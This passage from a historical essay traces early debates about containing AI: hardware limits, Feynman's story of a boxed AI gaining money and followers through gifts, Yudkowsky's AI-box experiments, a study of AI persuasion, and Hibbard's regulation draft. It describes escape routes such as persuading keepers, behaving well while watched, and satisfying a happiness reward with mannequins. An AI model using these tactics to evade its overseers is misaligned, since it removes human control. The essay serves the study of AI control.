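
Leitl gave a reason to think such a limit could work. Below a certain threshold of hardware, which he measured by the number of stored bits and the speed at which the machine can change them, even provably optimal software would not exceed human scale. Because a seed AI rewrites its own software, a safe limit has to allow for the best program the machine could run, and nobody knew how good that program would be. If better software counts for as much as more hardware, an AI that began as Yudkowsky's equal could become the opponent he expected to lose to by making its software sixteen times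 as efficient, with no added processors.

Another difficulty, Leitl argued, was that even if every computer was small, the internet as a whole certainly had enough hardware, so people would still have to secure the networks against worms. An owner who limits an AI's hardware therefore also has to keep the AI off the network, so Rogers's plan needs a box as well.

Rogers expected the constrained AI to be extremely useful even while it worked below its potential. Its owners could use the money it earned to start moving people off the Earth and, he hoped, out of the local neighbourhood. He wanted to be watching "from a very safe distance" before anyone released an unconstrained AI on the planet. His plan therefore required a constrained AI that was still capable enough to earn a great deal.

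### Who would keep the limits in place

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute told Rogers to look realistically at the next twenty years at most. He doubted that there would be any "Turing Police", the agency in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* that stops AIs from becoming too intelligent. He said nobody would track down and contain everything that hackers and scientists dreamed up, and that getting into space in that time was completely unlikely. Atkins asked whether Rogers had any realistic ideas, and said the institute was not planning the kind of careless deployment Rogers had described.

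Atkins had been more hopeful about a single box in December 1998, when he imagined a large corporation building a "slave" superintelligence to bring down its rivals. The corporation would keep it in a physically secure room, cut off from all other computers, with very strict procedures for anyone dealing with it. He asked whether that wouldn't contain it, barring a silly television plot device or a wild discovery in physics. His objection in 2000 was about everybody else's AIs, so he could have held both views. It is a good objection to relying on containment worldwide, but it doesn't give a careful owner a reason to leave out the limits.

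Rogers replied to Atkins, although his message's timestamp is three hours earlier than that of the message he was answering. He opposed Turing police and even regulation, which he considered fruitless and wrong in principle. That left the owners to limit their own machines, but Rogers gave reasons to doubt that they would. He wrote that scientists have a very poor record of ensuring that a technology is used as they intend, rather than as people with "buckets of money and lots of power" intend. He also thought an AI arms race was plausible, in which a government would expand its AI as fast as it could while still, in theory, controlling it.

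A government in that position could keep Rogers's limits but raise them each time a rival raised its own. Rogers was somewhat reassured because he expected AI to improve fairly slowly, but Molloy replied that an arms race would create a motive to speed it up and might cause a superintelligence to emerge overnight.

Commercial demand could have the same effect. In a passage that Leitl quoted the next day, Finney expected companies to put each improvement in AI to work immediately, so the public would know what the machines could do and would be debating the dangers long before anything superhuman appeared. If people worried more about the dangers than the opportunities, he thought, they might well end up with Turing Police after all. Atkins thought it extremely unlikely that the government would outlaw this kind of software once the market for it was huge.

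Finney and Atkins both expected people to use AI early and widely. Finney thought this would warn society of the danger, while Atkins thought society would come to have benefits it could lose. Both effects can occur together, since the public can understand the danger and still refuse to give up the product, much as in the dependence argument.

Leitl, who had already talked of bombing rogue projects, called policing the most dangerous technologies an "opressive, nasty, violent and responsible thing to do". He thought enforcement would soon do more harm than good and provoke rebellion. In his view, it couldn't contain even most of the dangerous work, but it might reduce the number of places where a catastrophe could start. He didn't want any regulation until the field came near the danger threshold.

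Samantha Atkins preferred gradual progress to a dramatic release. She wanted people to take the "many thousands of small steps" that would come before an unconstrained AI, and to show at each one that it benefited everybody and was safe enough for the next. People whose work the machines took over would need an income and something sane to do. Her plan would let people learn from small failures, but it has no obvious stopping place, and by the later steps people would be relying on the earlier ones. She was also hardly looking for reasons to stop, because she complained that AI had been languishing since the hype of the 1980s and 1990s and wanted that to end.

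### Fabulich's pleading prisoner

Dan Fabulich, who had asked Finlayson a year earlier how he would like living in a sandbox, gave Rogers the most direct answer. He argued that an AI markedly smarter than people could try to convince them to let it out, and would probably succeed in the end. His argument did not depend on stories in which the AI hacks its way out with an LED and a ballpoint pen.

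Yudkowsky had focused on a single keeper at a terminal, but Fabulich pointed out that the AI's arguments against its imprisonment might reach a wider public, which could be easier to manipulate. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up permanently while it constantly begged for a little access, which could even be monitored. He wrote "Just a web browser!" in the voice of someone about to give in.

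Liberal democracies keep some people locked up for life even when they beg to be released, so pleading alone may not get an AI out of its box. But those prisoners have usually had a trial, while the AI would be confined for what it might do, so its supporters could say it was innocent. The argument's effect would depend on whether people believed an AI could suffer an injustice, as several subscribers already did.

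An owner could keep the AI's pleas secret, which would fit Rogers's idea of a military operation. The AI would then have only the staff to persuade. But an AI that few people know about can't have many customers, and Rogers was counting on the AI to earn a fortune.

Fabulich also considered an AI with no means of communicating. He wrote that its owner would have built "a giant space heater" and might as well terminate it.

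Fabulich had now covered an AI that talks its way out and an AI that says nothing, but Rogers was proposing one that talks and isn't clever enough to talk its way out. Fabulich assumed an AI "markedly smarter than we are", which Rogers's limits were meant to prevent. Fabulich's argument about persuasion therefore works against boxing a superintelligence, but it leaves open whether people would keep a weaker AI weak.

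### Wales's visitor and Feynman's five gifts

SL4 members discussed the problem in June 2001, in a thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". Jimmy Wales, who had helped launch Wikipedia five months earlier, imagined a superintelligence in a box. In his scenario, Yudkowsky has done his best to make it Friendly, but nobody can be sure he hasn't made a mistake. Wales goes into the box for thirty minutes with a gun but no key, and types a threat to fire all eleven rounds into the AI's processor.

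Wales's arrangement is clever because the visitor can destroy the machine but can't free it, even if it wins him over. In the earlier versions, the person who talked to the AI could also release it, so the AI had to persuade only one person. The time limit also helps, because however fast the AI thinks, it receives only what Wales can type in half an hour.

The engineer Carl Feynman replied on 15 June, the day the Singularity Institute launched *Creating Friendly AI*. He agreed that a superintelligence is easy to keep in a box if the goal is never to let it out. But he said that an effective jail must also be able to release its prisoner, and asked when that should happen. A year later, Yudkowsky noted that various people were still giving Crocker's answer, which was to release the AI when it has convinced its keepers. Wales's gun would not help determine whether the keepers were right to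 be convinced.

Feynman then told a story in which everyone is suspicious of the AI from the beginning. Five people visit it in turn, and each comes out with something valuable. The AI is very nice to all of them and never asks for its freedom. The requests come from the people it has helped:

| What a visitor brings out | What somebody then asks for | What the AI gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock tips that make him a billionaire | Permission for the AI to run a mutual fund, in return for five billion dollars | Control of billions of dollars |
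| Advice that saves her marriage | Telephone counselling for other couples | The trust of thousands of people |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A regular correspondence about further theorems | A worldwide reputation for being smarter than any human |
| Spiritual insights that start a mass movement | Personal counselling for the followers, who hold a vigil on the lawn | An organised legion of followers |
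| The formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia | A brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and patients | A squad of people with heavily rebuilt brains |

Feynman asked whether, if the owner refused all this, the board of directors, the government, the mob on the lawn, or a system administrator who had walked off with a backup tape would also refuse. He expected somebody to give way. The result would be fine if the AI stayed nice, but if it didn't, nobody could do anything about it by then. He concluded that people should build the AI to be Friendly instead of building it carelessly and then trying to confine it.

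Feynman pointed out that his story needs no "spooky mental control of humans". He thought such control was possible but left it out because he knew that some people disagreed. This makes his argument much harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky's or Fabulich's. The AI in his story doesn't try to persuade anyone to release it, so even a reader who believes that no words could make a determined keeper open the box can find the story plausible. The AI's visitors may be sincere, and right about how much good it could do.

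Wales's visitor would also have no reason to shoot the AI in this story, because he is there to destroy an AI that turns nasty and this one never does. A few weeks later, a subscriber called Miriam wrote to the Extropians list that people put down any dog that bites a human and would never tolerate a machine that even raised its voice. Molloy replied that he expected people who had spent billions on such a machine to side with it against impudent humans. Miriam may well have been right that people wouldn't tolerate such behaviour, but she still expected AIs to supersede humanity quietly, by pampering people "to oblivion", which is closer to what Feynman feared.

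Good behaviour in the box is weak evidence of good motives, because a patient AI with bad motives would behave the same way. Suppose people initially think the AI is equally likely to be Friendly or unfriendly, and a Friendly one would certainly get through five visits without a bad sign. If an unfriendly one certainly would too, they learn nothing from the visits and the odds stay even. If half of all unfriendly AIs would have slipped up by then, the chance that this one is Friendly rises to two in three. That is real evidence, but few people would risk the world on those odds. Meanwhile, five people have had their lives transformed, and each success makes the next concession more valuable and makes refusing it look more paranoid.

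### Whether limited use can stay limited

Feynman treated all five gifts alike, but some would create more pressure than others to let the AI out of the box. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its source, and anyone who wants more proofs can get them through the same narrow text channel. Similarly, people who buy electricity from a nuclear power station don't demand access to the reactor. An owner could let the mathematician in and turn the guru away, satisfying much of the demand without giving the AI any new powers.

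Marriage counselling is different because the AI has to talk to the thousands of couples it counsels. To develop drugs for other mental illnesses, it needs facts about brains, which it gets from a scanner and a laboratory in Feynman's story. Customers who buy services like these are paying for a wider channel between the AI and the outside world. An owner who sold only proofs would have a safer but presumably much smaller business.

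The conflict between usefulness and confinement is therefore a matter of degree, and it is greatest for Rogers, who needed enough money to move people off the planet. An AI that earned that much would have at least as many admirers as the one in Feynman's story, and its owners would have to keep refusing them until the evacuation was complete.

Rogers's limits give him some protection that Feynman's jailers lack. If the owners give in and let the public talk to an AI of roughly human ability, they release something like a very well-informed person, which may be a nuisance but which they could probably still switch off. The danger comes with the next request, for more hardware or for a connection to the internet, where Leitl thought the AI could find all the hardware it needed. The customers could simply argue that the AI had done so much good with so little.

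Granting the request would also become cheaper. In March 2001, Rogers wrote on SL4 that he expected military machines to cost vastly more than the people they replaced. Wales replied that they would be relatively cheap after another twenty or thirty years of Moore's Law, the steady fall in the price of computing power. Rogers objected that so much else would have changed by then that current military doctrine would be largely obsolete.

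Neither of them applied this to limits on an AI, but Wales's point is a strong argument against such limits. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, hardware that costs a million dollars will cost about a thousand dollars twenty years later. Even if the owners still kept their own machine within its limits, the administrator with the backup tape could by then afford to run a copy at home.

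## 2002 to 2008: the AI-box experiments

By 2002, subscribers had argued for more than five years, without evidence, about whether an AI could talk its way out of a box. Crocker trusted a careful keeper to judge the AI's reasoning, but Yudkowsky was almost certain that a superintelligence would persuade its keeper to release it. In March 2002 he began testing this by playing the AI himself.

The results were announced to the Extropians list on 6 July. Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) opens with a conversation he expected readers to recognise. Somebody proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. A sceptic replies that an AI smarter than a human would simply convince them. The box's advocate can't imagine how, because "I can always just say no". The sceptic then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at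 least two hours, and to pay the advocate $10 if he can't talk his way out.

The advocate believed that no text could make a resolved person release an AI. Yudkowsky believed that a superhuman mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He described both as very strong claims, and both could be false. Persuasion might work on some gatekeepers and fail on others, in which case a box would give some protection but wouldn't be safe.

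### The rules

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. In the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He wrote that he had followed the protocol's rules for the AI player in those games anyway, and that he wished he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper sooner.

The AI player may lie and may ignore the ethical limits that usually apply to argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine or to grant limited internet access doesn't count either, even if a real AI could obviously use one of these to escape.

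A single gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult friends. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the agreed time is up. Until then, the gatekeeper can't arrange to destroy the AI for asking to be freed. The AI player decides what happens in the imagined world, so that gatekeepers can't stall with demands that no human player could meet. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds on inspecting the AI's source code, though the gatekeeper may disregard it.

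These rules exclude most of what subscribers had proposed in the AI Jail thread a year earlier. Wales had given his visitor a gun but no way to release the AI. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper can release it, and has no equivalent of the gun for the first two hours. The AI in Feynman's story escapes by being generous and never asks for its freedom, which would count as a loss under the protocol. The game therefore tests only whether talk can change one person's decision. A real AI that failed at this might still escape in another way, and a real keeper would have defences that the gatekeeper lacks.

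Yudkowsky wrote that the game was meant to settle a disputed question, not to be fair, so it would be a legitimate answer if the AI player had no chance. He would play only against people who actually proposed to contain a superhuman AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them to let it out. He asked players to announce the game and the stake publicly beforehand. A gatekeeper who released the AI was to say so afterwards in a message, digitally signed if possible. Neither player was to reveal anything else unless both agreed.

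### The games and their results

The first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell, in March 2002. He would have received $10 for keeping the AI in, and he let it out.

David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list in the 1990s, was the second gatekeeper and knew that the first had released the AI. In Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he says that one release isn't proof and that he is still convinced nothing could make him do the same. Yudkowsky asked whether he also believed this of a transhuman AI. McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would get him to release it. They played in July for $20. The game lasted about four hours, because the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen, and it ended with McFadzean letting the AI out.

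In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also disclosed three games that he had never added to his page. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars (his example was $5,000) if he could get out. They didn't meet his conditions, because he thought they were merely curious and didn't sincerely believe that a superhuman AI would fail to get out, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped playing because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

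Justin Corwin, an SL4 subscriber, ran a much longer series. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, he played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him. *AI Boxing* reports that the two men got out of the box on "many - but not all" occasions, but gives no separate count for Corwin.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | When | Money at stake | Result |
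| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three challengers | By 2008 | Offers in the thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Corwin | 26 people he approached | Not stated | Not stated | Releases and refusals, not counted separately |

Yudkowsky won three of the five games he played, but his page still lists only two games, both wins. Until he volunteered his losses in the 2008 essay, anyone who relied on the page would have thought he had won every game. There is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone, but the omission made boxes look weaker than his full results did.

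The losses are weak evidence that gatekeepers hold out better when release would cost them real money. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. But if the money made no difference, two refusals distributed at random among the five games would both fall among the three high-stakes games 30 per cent of the time. The challengers also held different beliefs from Russell and McFadzean, so even a clearer pattern wouldn't show that the money was responsible.

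Other people kept playing after Yudkowsky stopped. Tuxedage, who had won an earlier game as the AI, accepted two more challenges to find out whether his win had been skill or luck, and lost both. One game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for releasing the AI. Another player lost as the gatekeeper and wrote a report titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

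### The debate of July 2002

Michael Wiik called the protocol "ridiculous" the day after the announcement and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, perhaps even about agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that cheating wouldn't help, because the AI hadn't won until the gatekeeper told everyone so. He added that getting a gatekeeper to consent to a breach of the rules would itself show something. He said the purpose was to refute people who couldn't imagine being convinced against their will.

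This deals only with cheating by the AI player. A gatekeeper could still have agreed to report a release for reasons outside the game, and outsiders had no way to check.

Colin Hales doubted that the situation could arise. He compared raising an AI in a box to learning the piano by correspondence, without ears, fingers or a keyboard. He believed a mind could understand people only by living in the same world as they do. An AI that understood its jailer well enough to win the argument therefore couldn't have grown up in a box, and a copy of an AI that had grown up outside would already be free.

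Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to go on proposing bigger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory, or plans to train the AI in the outside world and confine it afterwards. He thought all such plans would be moot if he could show that people couldn't keep the AI in. The second plan is a good reply to Hales, since an AI can learn about people outside the box and still be confined later.

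In a second message, Hales conceded that the scenario made a nice game but objected that confinement would teach the AI the wrong lessons. Prisons surround offenders with more bad examples, he wrote, and an AI raised in isolation would be "an AI worth fearing". He wanted it out of the box from its first day, learning to be nice from people who were open with it. He acknowledged that this would either work or kill everybody. Nobody in the exchange pressed him on whether a machine would learn kindness from kind treatment, as a child might, although Yudkowsky's argument against assuming that an AI would feel human resentment applies equally to human gratitude.

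Finney's response on 8 July was the most useful. He called the experiments fascinating and admitted that he would never have believed two hours of conversation could overcome what seemed a firm commitment. But he wondered how firm it had been. The gatekeepers said they were committed, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for refusing. He thought a release would impress readers much more if they could see how strongly the gatekeeper believed in those reasons.

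Yudkowsky thanked him, pointed out that McFadzean had held out for about four hours, and promised to suggest the change next time. He added it to his page as a reader's recommendation. His 2008 account of the three later games doesn't mention any public questioning.

Sandberg suggested role-playing the scenario with a committee of gatekeepers and a setting that gave them reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky was interested, but asked him to label the results as role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance. The distinction is a little awkward for his own test, because Russell and McFadzean also knew that there was no AI, and releasing it meant acting on something true only in the story.

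On 9 July, Zero Powers asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky said they were still secret, which was "part of the point". He argued that people who read them would say they wouldn't have fallen for it, but that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

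Yudkowsky was right to expect hindsight to make readers of a transcript overconfident, though some of them might have been correct. A transcript could reveal that the AI player had relied on something peculiar to that gatekeeper or to the game, and somebody designing a real box would need to know that. The secrecy also kept anyone from using the games to train better gatekeepers. By 2008 Yudkowsky had disclosed only that his method involved no "super-clever special trick" and that he had done it "the hard way".

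### How much a release proves

A single release refutes the claim that no text could move a resolved person, but only if the gatekeeper was resolved, which is why Finney's question matters. A defender of boxes can answer that Russell and McFadzean must have been less determined than they thought. That may be true, but it doesn't make the plan workable. The owner of a real AI has to choose a gatekeeper beforehand, by asking candidates how sure they are and perhaps watching how they behave. If resolve counts as genuine only after it has survived the conversation, the owner can't use it to choose anyone.

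McFadzean's case is the stronger of the two because he knew that somebody else had given in, and he had considered whether he might too. He expected that nothing would persuade him because he couldn't imagine what would, but he gave in later that month. Yudkowsky described this mistake in 2008, when he wrote that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has merely run a search that "hasn't yet turned up a path".

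Yudkowsky also did better than he had reason to expect. In 1999 he had given himself a ten per cent chance of talking his way out, and only against a cooperative and very intelligent keeper. At that rate, his chance of winning at least three of five games would be a little under one per cent. Either he had underestimated how easily people can be persuaded, or releasing an imaginary AI is much easier than releasing a real one, or both.

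It is hard to say whether the imaginary stakes made gatekeepers more or less likely to release the AI. A gatekeeper knows that releasing it won't hurt anyone, which makes it easier to give in. But the cures and riches the AI offers are imaginary too, while the money for refusing is real. Yudkowsky quoted people on the Something Awful forums who couldn't understand why anyone would give up $10 when there was no AI at the other end. A real gatekeeper would risk far more by releasing the AI and might also give up far more by refusing.

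Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three of his five gatekeepers released the AI. Even if the five had been a random sample of people, that result would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. But they had volunteered to spend hours being persuaded by somebody known for arguing. A company or government could choose duller and more obstinate gatekeepers, but it might not, because the people most likely to get the job are those who built the AI, and many of them would badly want it to succeed.

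A human player's win is stronger evidence about real AIs than a loss is. If a human can persuade a gatekeeper, a mind that argues better presumably can too, but a human's failure is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky's two losses therefore refute the idea that any clever person can get out of any box, which he had never claimed. His actual claim was about a superhuman mind, and the wins gave it some support while the losses did little to weaken it. Because the experiments could hardly have counted against that claim, they weren't a severe test of it.

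A low success rate could still be serious if an AI gets many attempts. If each conversation has a one per cent chance of ending in release, the chance that at least one of 100 conversations ends that way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This assumes that the conversations are independent and that the owners keep allowing them, but a sensible owner would probably stop after the first alarming one.

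### Real prisoners and their guards

In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser started a discussion of Yudkowsky's page outside the lists, on the forum of *Eclipse Phase*, a science-fiction role-playing game. Sandberg, who posted there as Arenamontanus, thought the AI-box games were a good reason not to be overconfident about controlling smart systems. But he also reported the best counterexample, a colleague's observation that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way.

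Sandberg attributed the difference to the system of people a prisoner faces. A prison can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions, so it can be much harder to persuade than any individual in it. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get past another guard at the front door, who probably cares much less about freeing that prisoner. Another poster observed that therapists regularly talk to prisoners without having keys to the cells.

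Yudkowsky's rules exclude all of this. His page suggests committee games as a variant, but he said he didn't have time to run them. Requiring several gatekeepers to agree could make an AI much less likely to get out. If it had a 60 per cent chance of persuading each gatekeeper and needed to persuade three of them separately, its chance would fall to about 22 per cent. At ten per cent each, it would fall to one in a thousand. These figures assume that the gatekeepers decide independently. The extra gatekeepers would help much less if the argument that persuaded one of them persuaded all three.

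The comparison with prisons is limited, because human prisoners are no cleverer than their guards and a prison doesn't need its inmates' advice. Sandberg noted that an AI might get out without anyone "freeing" it, for instance if somebody built what it recommended. He suggested sending its answers to someone other than the person asking the questions. Like Wales's arrangement, this separates the power to release the AI from the conversation with it. Parole boards are perhaps the closest human equivalent to Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, since they talk to prisoners and decide whether to release them. A poster who mentioned parole boards thought that unreformed criminals could win them over.

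One participant, who described himself as a scientist, doubted that the games had happened, since the players could have been one person using two names or could have agreed to pretend. Sandberg replied that he knew some of those involved and found them very sincere, though he admitted that the questioner now had to judge Sandberg's own credibility. Yudkowsky's losses make an outright fake less likely, because someone inventing a record would probably not have included them. Sandberg wanted a proper version of the experiment, without the secrecy, that academics could cite as more than an anecdote. He thought it might convince the surprising number of AI researchers who didn't realise that AIs could be hard to control.

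### AI against expert human persuaders

Yudkowsky and Corwin were humans imitating a persuasive AI. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how persuasive actual AI systems were, although they didn't use the AI-box setup. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

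In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with a partner who was trying to raise the rating. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned either a human or one of several AI models as the partner, and didn't tell the participant which. Participants then rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that in a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

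The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The best laypeople had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

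| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own gain was about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. The researchers estimated that no individual human persuader in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

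To try to close the gap, they then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters gained 9.7 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. Participants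 could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. This is a problem for Crocker's plan, in which the keeper has to judge the AI's case for its own release.

In the last experiment, persuasion could cost participants a small amount of money, because they received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

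None of these people had been told to guard anything or had promised to refuse, and changing their minds about a policy put nobody in danger. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for 14 minutes of typing, but far short of taking over a human mind. The experiments didn't measure how often a forewarned gatekeeper would give in. They do support Yudkowsky's 2002 assumption that an AI could be more persuasive than a capable human. They also weaken Hales's piano argument, because language models that learned about people mostly from text out-argued world champions.

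The effects faded over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the three policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They also detected no lasting effect on donations. The owner of a real AI could therefore require a long delay, with no further contact, between deciding to release it and releasing it. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers couldn't impose such a delay because his rules let the AI player skip it.

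The results also support limiting the AI's speed and the length of its messages, a precaution similar to the half hour that Wales allowed his visitor. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and Yudkowsky had got out of the box three times while typing at human speed.

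## 2003 to 2008: whether anyone would have the time and authority to stop an AI

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew from the start that they were guarding something dangerous, and nobody disputed their right to keep it locked up. The owner of a real AI may have neither advantage. Somebody has to notice the danger before the AI can prevent a shutdown, and somebody needs the power to order one, perhaps against the owner's wishes. Every plan for switching off an AI relies on both, usually implicitly. In 1960, Wiener had addressed whether people would notice the danger in time. Most list members had rejected the Turing police but had not worked out who else would order a shutdown.

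*Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable", and had relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, thought this was a serious mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He sent the critique to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

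Hibbard replied that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned the computers, rather than researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Those owners would want profit or power. An individual might well have the crucial idea, but a rich organisation would buy it or hire the inventor, or a government would seize it, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, and an agency to monitor its development and enforce the rules, much as governments already restrained the makers of cars and household chemicals. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so owners could interpret them to suit themselves.

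### Yudkowsky's six disagreements

Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence to maximise its profits wouldn't end up ruling the world, because it wouldn't understand AI well enough to get what it had asked for. Anyone fighting over an AI's values was therefore, he wrote, "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

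He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on the computers behind it, and everyone has much the same kind of AI.
- There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI, so everyone's AIs improve at about the same rate.
- Giving an AI whatever morality one likes is easy.
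- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Officials can identify the features of an AI over which society and its builders have conflicting interests, and those conflicts matter more than the builders' competence.

Yudkowsky agreed that his own guidelines were incomplete, but said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the problem well enough to have written them. He saw no chance of forcing someone who opposed Friendly AI to build one. He conceded that if a program had major social effects but couldn't rapidly improve itself, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics", so the two men were partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

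Hibbard denied holding most of the six views. He said he had never claimed that safe AI was easy, and he asked "Where did this come from?" about the claim that there would be no takeoff. He used nuclear power to argue that officials could judge a design. Government workers already regulated reactors, and Americans had decided through their political process to stop building new ones.

The comparison with nuclear reactors shows that officials can supervise a complicated technology and that a worried public can halt it. But reactor inspectors and designers rely on the same well-tested physics, and a reactor does not behave better because it is being inspected. In 2003 nobody had a comparable science of AI goals.

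### A regulation, on request

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard supplied a draft three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

The draft covers any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must start with human happiness as the only thing its learning process rewards. It would measure happiness with a program that behaviour experts had trained to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, which he hoped was low enough that no machine below the limit would be much more intelligent than a human. That was 25 times the speed of the computing centre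 he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear. Anyone with a harmless learning program that needed more speed could apply for an exemption and an inspection.

In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. A looser version would also license private projects, place inspectors inside the design teams, and require the designers to prove that they complied. Treaties and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would cover other countries. Police would find illegal projects through informers and the large computers those projects needed.

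Hibbard also wanted chip makers to build a control into every chip faster than N divided by 1,000 or 10,000. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single closely connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. An ordinary off switch works only if somebody notices a problem and uses it, but these chips would stop by default, so a slow or undecided regulator would leave the machine off. This is the best idea in the draft because it removes much of the need to notice danger in time.

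Hibbard's plan still depends on setting the limit at the right level. He listed several "wild cards" that could upset it, including Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. Another was the possibility that Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, would reach human-level intelligence at only 10¹¹ operations per second. That is a ten-thousandth of N, so a single unrestricted chip could run it. Rogers's hardware limits had faced the same problem, because nobody knew how good the software could get. Hibbard argued that no plan could meet every contingency and that the strategy would have to adapt, but a breakthrough on ordinary hardware would give regulators very little warning.

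Yudkowsky attacked the value the AI was supposed to have. In a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could be satisfied by a drug or by "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins. The AI would appear to work until it could replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight. Until then, inspectors would see an AI that made people happy and would renew its certificate.

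Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with things like family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But an AI could understand all this about people and still want only what its training had rewarded, as Bostrom's distinction between knowing and wanting implies. Hibbard also did not answer the point about appearances, which is the more damaging one for a regulator.

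### How much warning an off switch needs

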